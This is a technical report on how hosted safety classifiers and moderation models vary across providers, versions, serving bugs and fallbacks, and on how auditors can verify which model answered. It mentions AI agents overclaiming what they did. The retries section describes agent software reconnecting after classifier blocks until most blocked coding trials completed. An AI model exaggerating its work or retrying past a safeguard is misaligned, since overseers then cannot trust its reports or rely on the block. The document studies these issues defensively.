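Endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro were much more alike. In early August, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed nine endpoints with scores from 97% to 107% of the reference, and most matched it statistically. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored highest. Fireworks scored 98% for this model but 86% for gpt-oss-120b at the same time, so a provider's good result on one model is weak evidence about its results on another model.

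The index compares total scores, so it can miss flipped verdicts that cancel out, which matters to someone choosing a guard. A score of 104% also differs from the reference, even though it looks like an improvement.

### Moonshot's checks for providers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built its own test for providers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users saw odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot traced "a significant portion" of the cases to wrong decoding parameters but did not give a number, so the size of that share is unknown. In response, it made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

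This didn't account for everything. Moonshot then found a sharp difference between its own API and a third party's on another benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread. It released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, with six checks:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the required parameters, such as temperature and top-p |
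| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which can expose cache bugs and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks |

An endpoint must pass the first check before the others begin. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of the results. It also gives providers early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

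An earlier version of the verifier helped an engineer find faults in how vLLM served Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that only 218 tool calls succeeded at first, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's API. The main problem was that vLLM dropped a chat template setting that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a different data format, which the template pasted into the prompt as raw code. Fixing the template problems more than quadrupled the number of successful calls.

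Both faults could affect even a guard that never calls tools. Without the marker, a guard might continue the customer's question about the filing cabinet instead of classifying it. The stray code from an empty message would become part of the text the guard classifies. In both cases the server would still return a response, so a deployer who watched only for error messages would miss the fault.

Moonshot's fixed temperature is sensible for a chatbot but can be a problem for moderation. Someone moderating texts with Kimi in thinking mode through Moonshot's API couldn't turn off sampling, so borderline texts could get different verdicts from one request to the next.

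### Classification on hosted models

Two studies are closer to moderation because they compare labels instead of benchmark scores. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) classified the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times to eight open models through the routing service OpenRouter, which passed the requests to 33 providers in total. The share of sentences that received the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, labels at temperature zero were perfectly repeatable.

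These figures make the labels seem less consistent than they are, because 100 identical labels is a strict standard. If a sentence had a 1% chance of an unusual label on each run, it would get the same label 100 times only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but two runs would differ on it only about 2% of the time.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within providers rather than between them. Choosing one provider and turning off routing would therefore have removed less than half of their variation. It would still be worthwhile, because it removes one source of disagreement and makes the rest easier to measure.

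*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) compared two hosted copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy judged whether the evidence about a claim supported it, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Both received the same prompts and cases and used greedy decoding, but they gave the same verdict on only 217 of 279 cases.

Each copy was run only once, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement would also appear between two runs of the same copy. But run-to-run variation should change verdicts about equally in both directions. On the cases the benchmark labels as conflicting, 28 verdicts changed from "supports" or "refutes" on the first copy to "conflicting" on the second, while only five changed the other way. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries, so the copies probably differed systematically.

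More than a fifth of the verdicts differed between the two copies, but a deployer looking for borderline scores would have found none. On the second copy, which returned probabilities, the model's written verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. Na found much the same with a reasoning guard.

The 22% figure comes from one model on one task with four possible verdicts, so it is not an estimate for guards in general. It is most relevant to gpt-oss-safeguard, which derives from gpt-oss and also reasons before answering.

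### What carries over to guards

Some faults that lower benchmark scores can't affect a guard that answers in one word, but others affect every kind of guard. The table applies the evidence from general-purpose models to the two main kinds of guard that write their verdicts.

| Difference between endpoints | Guard that answers in one word | Guard that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call parsing | No effect unless the verdict is sent as a tool call | Same |
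| Output limit | Rarely matters | Can remove the verdict |
| Ignored reasoning effort | No effect | Can change the verdict |
| Short context window | Can cut off a long conversation or policy | Same, with less room because reasoning also takes up space |
| Wrong chat template | Can change or prevent verdicts on any text | Same |
| Different precision or engine | Mostly changes close calls | Can change the reasoning and then the verdict |
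| Sampling defaults | Mostly change close calls | Can change the reasoning and then the verdict |

A guard that answers in one word should therefore vary less between competent providers than gpt-oss-120b does on the Endpoint Accuracy Index. If two endpoints use the right template and greedy decoding, the remaining differences should be mostly numerical. Judging by the tests of batching and quantization, they would change between a fraction of a percent and several percent of verdicts. A wrong template could change more than that.

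Reasoning effort is especially worth checking for gpt-oss-safeguard, because an endpoint with the fault Azure had in 2025 would accept a request for high effort, reason at medium effort and return a correctly formatted verdict. The deployer could still notice that the answers were shorter than on the reference deployment.

The policy can also differ between deployments. gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* supplies its own for a benchmark comparison. Two published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore reflect different policies, so comparing them is weak evidence about the providers that served it.

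### The missing study

A direct test would run the same texts through the same guard on several providers and on a reference deployment. It should do this for at least one guard that answers in a word, such as Llama Guard 4, and one that reasons, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It would have to use the same policy, template and sampling settings wherever the provider allows it.

Researchers who send requests through a router need to control which provider answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether AI agents exaggerate what they have done, fixed the provider in every OpenRouter request and disabled fallbacks. It then checked the provider recorded for each of 200 runs and found no mismatch. The study ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on two providers each, ten times per scenario, and reported each provider's results separately.

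The guard study should also record what happened to each request and put missing verdicts in their own category. The checklist in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) includes the context limit, the number of input and output tokens, and whether the request was completed or retried. Input token counts are especially useful for a guard, because a different count for the same text can reveal a changed template or a truncated conversation.

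Each provider should judge every text several times, so that the researchers can separate differences between providers from each provider's own randomness. Suppose provider A flags a text with probability a, and provider B flags it with probability b. One run from each will disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs on A will disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two on B with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of those two rates from the disagreement between providers leaves

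excess disagreement = (a − b)².

If A flags the filing-cabinet question 60% of the time and B flags it 90% of the time, single runs from the two disagree 42% of the time. Two runs from A disagree 48% of the time and two from B disagree 18% of the time, for an average of 33%. The disagreement between providers exceeds that average by 9 percentage points, or 0.3², the square of the difference between their flag rates. Averaged over all texts, this excess is zero only if both providers flag each text equally often. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so the researchers should spread them over different times of day and alternate between providers.

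The number of texts determines how small a difference the study can detect. With 2,000 texts and a measured flip rate of 1%, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. With 200 texts and the same rate, it would run from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The sample should include ordinary traffic as well as harmful texts, because a benchmark of obvious cases would have few scores near the threshold and make the providers look more alike than they are in use.

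Finally, the researchers should report flips in each direction separately for harmful and harmless texts, and publish the verdict on every text. They could also run the guard on several engines on their own hardware, as Pape and colleagues did with general-purpose models. If those engines agreed but the providers didn't, the cause would more likely be a provider's settings, precision or template than the engine.

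## What happens when a provider changes its service or a fallback answers?

A provider can change a guard's verdicts without any change to the deployer's code, by replacing the model offered under a given name, serving it incorrectly, or closing the service. A fallback can also change verdicts for a few minutes or hours while the first-choice guard is unavailable. How much the verdicts change depends mostly on what takes over. Another copy of the same weights will usually agree with the first on nearly all texts, but a different guard may follow a different policy. If no guard is available, the software has to either allow or block every text.

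### Floating names and dated versions

Providers often offer a model under both a floating name and a dated name. A floating name, such as omni-moderation-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently serves. A dated name, such as omni-moderation-2024-09-26 in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, refers to one fixed version. OpenAI calls fixed versions snapshots and recommends them for keeping a model's behaviour consistent.

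Deployers who copy the official examples get the floating name. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, uses omni-moderation-latest in all its sample code. So does API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, which documents a gateway, a program that sits between an application and its AI models and can check each request. The OpenAI guide warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". A deployer who blocks texts that score above 0.7 for violence would have to recheck that number regularly. Deployers can avoid this by using the service's own yes-or-no flag, but then OpenAI decides how strict their filter is.

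A dated version stays the same only until the provider retires it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire its older moderation models, and it shut them down on October 27 of that year. The shutdown included the numbered version, text-moderation-007, and the names ending in "stable" and "latest", so every customer had to move. OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the replacement detected additional kinds of harm and that the company had calibrated its scores to reflect how likely a text was to match a category. A threshold tuned on the old scores might therefore not suit the new ones.

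OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice. The policy also matters to deployers who use a general-purpose model as a moderator. For example, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini shuts down on December 11, 2026. A notice period lets a deployer run the old and new models on the same texts while both are available, count the verdicts that change and refit the threshold.

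### The Perspective API

The best evidence on how updates affect verdicts comes from the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that used or studied the API, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions or publishing a list of changes. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all.

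Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changes to a provider's service in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored about 99,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models write toxic text. The published scores dated from before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. In total, roughly 10% of the verdicts flipped, far more than from most of the effects of batching or quantization.

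The rate on ordinary comments was probably lower. The dataset was built with a quarter of its sentences from each quarter of the old score range. High scores are rare in ordinary text, so this method would have collected many sentences that the old model scored too high, and a better model would lower their scores. Some of the flips were presumably corrections. In early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

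Even a few months of updates to Perspective could change how models compared. HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models, had used Perspective to score text from 37 models, adding new models over time. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd based on the same text.

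Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to run the old model on new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a deployer can still compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts. To compare the two on its own traffic, the deployer has to save Perspective's scores before the service ends.

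Some users will move to a very different kind of classifier. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply recommends a feature that uses a general-purpose language model to sort posts according to each community's needs. The feature is more flexible than a toxicity score, but a forum that switches to it will apply a new policy as well as a new model.

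### Faults in serving

Even a fixed version can misbehave if the provider makes a mistake in running it. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the company's own account:

| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Requests routed wrongly by context window | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour, on August 31 |
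| Misconfigured servers that corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug in the step that finds the most likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and each bug's symptoms varied by chip, so user reports didn't suggest a single cause. On September 12, Anthropic wrote on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations. The corrupted output had begun more than two weeks earlier.

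These bugs affected chat models, and Anthropic's account doesn't measure their effect on moderation. But people use such models to label text, as Larsen did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The compiler bug is the most worrying of the three for this use. A server that drops the most likely token could return "safe" even when the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 99%. This could happen however wide the margin between the two labels, and requesting the model by a dated name wouldn't prevent it.

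### Four kinds of fallback

Requests to hosted models can also fail. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) planned 45,600 requests to 38 language models through the routing service OpenRouter. After retries, 65 requests ended in an error and another 133 in a truncated answer. At the same error rate, not counting truncated answers, a guard would give no verdict on about 1,400 of every million texts. The deployer has to decide in advance what happens to those texts.

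The mildest fallback is to the same weights at another provider. If that provider uses the right template and settings, at most several percent of verdicts should change. A router can also switch providers when nothing has failed, such as when another is cheaper or faster. A deployer who wants only the tested copy has to specify the provider, specify the precision if that provider offers more than one, and turn off fallbacks, but then an outage produces an error instead of a verdict. A reasonable compromise is to allow fallback only to providers whose copies the deployer has tested.

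When a different classifier takes over, the system keeps working, but the replacement may use different category names, score scales and definitions of harm.

An application can accidentally let text through without a classifier having checked it. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a chatbot's reply. If the check fails, OpenAI returns an error in place of the scores, but the chatbot still writes its reply. An application that checks only for a flag will find none and may show the reply. The Python example in OpenAI's guide avoids this by checking for the error and stopping.

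When no classifier is available, a system can block the text. API7 tells users of its gateway to keep this setting, which its menu labels "safer", and to allow five seconds for the check. Blocking is safer against harmful requests, but if a service for people in distress blocked every message during an outage, it would turn away people who need help.

### Why an average hides an outage

Suppose the main guard misses 4% of harmful texts and handles 95% of traffic. The other 5% goes to a different guard that misses 20%. The overall miss rate is

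0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%.

If the 5% comes from a single outage, that outage lasts 36 hours in a 30-day month, during which the system misses one harmful text in five instead of one in 25.

The next table shows how all four fallbacks compare if the main guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts, another provider's copy of it misses 5% of harmful texts and blocks 1% of harmless ones, and the different guard blocks 3% of harmless ones.

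| What takes over | Harmful texts missed, whole month | Harmful texts missed, during the outage | Harmless texts blocked, whole month | Harmless texts blocked, during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights elsewhere | 4.05% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Different guard | 4.8% | 20% | 1.1% | 3% |
| None, text let through | 8.8% | 100% | 0.95% | 0% |
| None, text blocked | 3.8% | 0% | 5.95% | 100% |

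A monthly report would show a miss rate of 8.8% for a system that had no protection for a day and a half.

The calculation also assumes that harmful texts arrive evenly over the month. If attackers notice the outage and a quarter of the month's harmful texts arrive during it, the overall miss rate with the different guard rises to 8% (0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%). The average therefore has to be weighted by the share of harmful texts each guard received, which can differ from its share of total traffic.

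If the guard times out on a random 5% of requests and the software lets those through, the failures are scattered evenly over time and no outage appears in the logs. But a user who sends the same request 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one attempt goes unchecked.

A deployer can measure the fallback's performance before an outage by running it on the same labelled texts as the main guard. By also logging which guard gave each verdict, the deployer can tell when those measurements apply.

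### Why thresholds and labels don't carry over

Guards disagree partly because their developers had different policies in mind. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for several guards on two collections of labelled prompts:

| Guard | OpenAI's moderation benchmark | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 73.5 | 67.8 |
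| WildGuard-7B | 72.1 | 89.4 |

WildGuard is the worst of the four guard models on OpenAI's benchmark and the best on Aegis. The Qwen Team found that it fits Aegis's strict labels well but flags too much by OpenAI's more permissive ones. The team suspects that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot can still give a safe answer, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked before they reach the chatbot. A deployer who chose ShieldGemma for a permissive service and kept WildGuard as the backup would probably block many more borderline requests during an outage.

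Giving both models the same written policy helps but doesn't make them interchangeable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the social network Bluesky to compare Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it derives from, and Mistral's Shieldstral with a general-purpose Mistral model. The "safe" posts came from verified organizations, and human reviewers found nothing harmful in them.

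| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Harmful random posts caught | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 96% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 88% | 1.6% |

On the random posts, Llama 4 reached an F1 of 0.44. Llama Guard reached 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Someone who used Llama 4 as a moderator and Llama Guard as a specialist backup would get worse moderation when the backup answered, with more missed violations and more wrongly flagged posts. Under the same policy, switching from Mistral to Shieldstral would more than triple the share of posts flagged.

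The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because their developers trained them to judge conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The figures for harmful posts caught are also rough, since reviewers judged only 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts harmful.

General-purpose models also apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen3.5 labelled safe. When prompted for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often couldn't agree on which model was right.

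Copying a threshold from one guard to another can go wrong even if both follow the same policy and both are accurate. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated for such a mix. A score of 0.8 then means that a text is four times as likely to be harmful as harmless. In traffic where only 2.7% of texts are harmful, like the random Bluesky posts, the odds are

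4 × 0.027 / 0.973 = 0.11,

which corresponds to a probability of 10%. A second guard, calibrated for this traffic, would give the same text a score of 0.1. Neither is wrong, but a deployer who kept the threshold of 0.8 when switching from the first guard to the second would miss most of what the first one caught.

The labels may not match either. The filing-cabinet question is polite, so its toxicity score should be low, but it might fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers advice on breaking the law, such as "how to shoplift". Qwen3Guard's nearest category is called "Non-violent Illegal Acts". If the shop's software blocks a text only when it finds the label "illicit", it would let the text through even when Qwen3Guard correctly flagged it.

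Some categories in one guard have no counterpart in another. Qwen3Guard covers politically sensitive misinformation. On the Qwen Team's own set of Chinese political prompts, its 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, while Llama Guard 4 reached 18.9. Falling back from Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard 4 would leave that category almost unguarded. A score of zero can also mean that the model did not check the category. OpenAI notes that its model returns zero for text-only categories, such as harassment, when the input contains only images.

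### When a classifier triggers the fallback

In some systems, a safety classifier triggers a switch to a different main model. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under three levels of security restrictions. One agent used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic protects with classifiers for requests that could help with either an attack or legitimate work. When the classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, and the switch isn't visible to the agent.

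Of 801 trials with Fable, 27.6% contained at least one answer from Opus, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's report on the same benchmark. Opus answered 29.9% of all requests. The guard was working and its verdict caused each switch to Opus, so these figures don't measure how often a guard failed and another took over.

This average also combines very different trials. Fable answered every request in 72.4% of trials, Opus answered every request in 12.9%, and the remaining 14.7% had answers from both. The researchers could tell these trials apart because their gateway recorded which model answered each request.

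A switch like this can also affect any monitor the deployer runs. The monitor now receives replies from a different model, so tests on the first model's replies may not predict how well the monitor works. A probe trained on the first model would stop working altogether.

The same study shows how retries can weaken a block. OpenAI's own classifiers interrupted 43 trials with GPT-5.6 Sol after flagging the content as a possible cybersecurity risk. The agent software reconnected and tried again, and 25 of those trials ran to completion. Davidovich and colleagues call the flagging stochastic, but the completed trials don't prove that the classifiers gave different verdicts on identical text, because the model may have written something different on the second attempt.

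Either way, software that treats a block as a dropped connection will retry, which gives a borderline request several chances to pass. If a guard flags the filing-cabinet question 60% of the time and the software tries up to three times, the guard blocks all three attempts only 21.6% of the time (0.6³). Retrying makes sense when the guard returned no verdict, but not when the verdict was "unsafe".

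## Can an outsider tell which model and settings produced a verdict?

An outsider can usually tell when an endpoint serves a completely different model, but identifying its settings is harder. With only API access, an auditor can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a known copy of the model. An auditor who also has the weights can recompute the answers and detect smaller changes, such as quantization. Showing which model and settings produced a particular verdict requires the provider's cooperation. Researchers built most of these methods for chatbots, so a deployer who wants to know whether a safety classifier's verdicts have changed also needs to test the verdicts directly.

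### With the API alone

A chatbot that samples its words at random gives varying answers to the same question, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the model or settings differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead tested whether two sets of answers come from the same source, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. They collected several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the endpoint being tested, then measured how similar the answers were within each set and between the sets. If both sets come from the same model and settings, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set. To find out how much these similarities can differ by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and measure the difference after each shuffle.

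The test's main measure of similarity was the number of positions at which two answers had the same token. It typically detected a quantized or otherwise altered model 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 hosted Llama endpoints, for less than a dollar each.

The measure of similarity determines which differences the test can find. If the auditor compares only the verdict in each answer, the test detects only changes in how often each verdict appears. If the auditor compares every word, the test may flag an endpoint for a wording change that affects no verdicts.

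Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tried to identify the model itself from one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell". Many models give the same common answers, but each also has unusual ones that it tends to repeat. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then looked for the model most likely to have given an endpoint's answers. The estimated probability of an answer is

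(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how often Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. Suppose N is 8 and V is 20. If one model said "petrichor" six times and another never did, their probabilities are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. Adding 0.1 prevents one new answer from ruling a model out. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

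In October 2026, Parikh tested 104 endpoints of 14 open models on OpenRouter, choosing the provider for each request and turning fallbacks off. Each endpoint was due to answer all 96 questions four times. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20 in total. Parikh couldn't score eight endpoints, because four returned no data and four claimed a model that wasn't among the 94. Of the other 96, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. These four did not:

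| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of claimed model, of 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the right model with reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The first case has evidence beyond the one-word answers. When asked, the supposed Llama model gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The provider also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, which exactly matches the counts from Gemma's tokenizer. Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer would give 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. The Kimi case shows that changing a setting can make one model look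 like another. When Parikh turned reasoning off at other providers of Kimi K2.5, the copies that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with the pooled answers of the same model's other providers on the same day. This flagged 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches. The other 18 still matched the model they claimed, so their settings or prompts probably differed. For example, 11 of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%. For a deployer, this comparison is more useful than identification because it can reveal such differences in settings. However, if most of a model's providers shared a fault, the comparison would flag a correctly run endpoint.

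These questions can't identify a dedicated guard model, because it would presumably answer "Name a smell" with a verdict such as "safe". They can help check the identity of a general-purpose model that a deployer uses as a moderator.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts to test companies that resell access to other developers' models. Good models all answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from run to run. On questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. The researchers kept questions that the reference model answered consistently, asked it those questions again to measure how often its answers changed, and counted how often the reseller's endpoint gave a different answer from the recorded one.

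The test flags an endpoint only if it disagrees more often than the reference model's own inconsistency could plausibly explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted 1.3% of its recorded answers. With 224 questions, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.4%. One reseller's endpoint disagreed on 5.4% and passed, because chance could explain the excess over 4.4%. Another disagreed on 13.4% and failed.

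In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Among the 28 real reseller endpoints in the main table, it flagged seven, six of them for Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the decision threshold. Fang and colleagues caution that a flag shows only a statistical inconsistency with the reference, and that finding the cause requires independent evidence.

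The method is also designed to tolerate changes in system prompt and temperature. In 30 comparisons of a model with itself under such changes, it raised no false alarms, while Gao and colleagues' test raised 29. This tolerance helps when accusing a reseller of substituting a model, but it is a drawback when checking a guard, because the same changes can flip the guard's verdicts.

### With the weights

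An auditor who has the weights can run the model and check the provider's output token by token. But rounding changes some tokens even when the provider has done nothing wrong, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each token is from the one the auditor's copy would have chosen.

The method relies on how common serving software samples tokens. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can reproduce them. The auditor runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and computes the totals at every position.

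The score is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token, so it is zero when that token has the highest total. Suppose the auditor's copy gives "Queens" a total of 21.30 and "New" a total of 21.28, and the provider's answer has "New". The score is 0.02, which rounding could easily produce. If the total for "New" were 19.30, the score would be 2, which rounding would rarely produce. The auditor caps extreme scores and averages the rest over many tokens.

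To decide how large an average is suspicious, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct setup on different GPUs and split the model between them in different ways. They then tested how well the scores separated these honest runs from altered ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

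| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs already differed from each other. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

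A second version detects 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the provider must send a compressed record of the model's activations with the output. This version checks that the model processed the text correctly, but not that it generated the text.

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A large difference is therefore evidence of a different setup, but not necessarily a worse one.

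The method needs many tokens, which is a problem for guards that write short verdicts. Llama Guard 3 writes about three tokens per verdict, so collecting 300 tokens would take about 100 verdicts. Even that would probably not be enough, because on clear cases an altered copy writes the same word as the original. The method suits reasoning guards better because they write hundreds of tokens. In both cases the auditor learns whether the batch as a whole looks right, not whether a particular verdict was affected. The method also can't check a closed service such as OpenAI's moderation API, because outsiders don't have its weights.

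### With the provider's cooperation

A provider can run a model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software the enclave loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestations to link a safety test to the model that users later reach. The protocol relies on hashes, short codes that change if any part of a file changes.

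First, the provider can have an enclave quantize the model and attest that the smaller version came from the original. Next, the provider loads the encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and data, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. Finally, when a user sends a prompt, an enclave checks that its model's hash matches the published one and returns the answer with a new attestation. That attestation covers the model, prompt, answer and test result, so it can show which model produced a particular verdict.

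The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second with a 4-bit Llama model, while a GPU produced 202 with the 16-bit model. At that speed, a reasoning guard that writes 238 tokens would take over two minutes per text. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure seems to leave out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, imply a factor of about 48. They expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

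Relying on an attestation also means trusting the hardware's maker, which for the prototype was Amazon, and researchers have broken the protections of some enclaves. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless, so someone still has to inspect it. An attestation covers a guard's template, policy and threshold only if the hardware measures them. An attested guard could still receive a truncated conversation, or the deployer's software could misread its answer.

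The quantization step also lets a provider test the 4-bit version and serve the original, on the assumption that one approximates the other. But quantization can flip several percent of verdicts, so a test of the 4-bit version doesn't establish what the original will do.

In *AEX* (2026), the service signs a receipt linking each request to its output, which is easier to deploy than an enclave but doesn't show which model ran. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular computation took place without revealing the weights, but they are slow to produce. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to process the text. Such proofs also cover an integer version of the model. Near a tie, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic can give a different answer from the integer version, and then an honest provider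 can't produce a proof. For a guard, these near-ties would be the borderline texts, where a proof would be most useful.

### Testing a guard's verdicts

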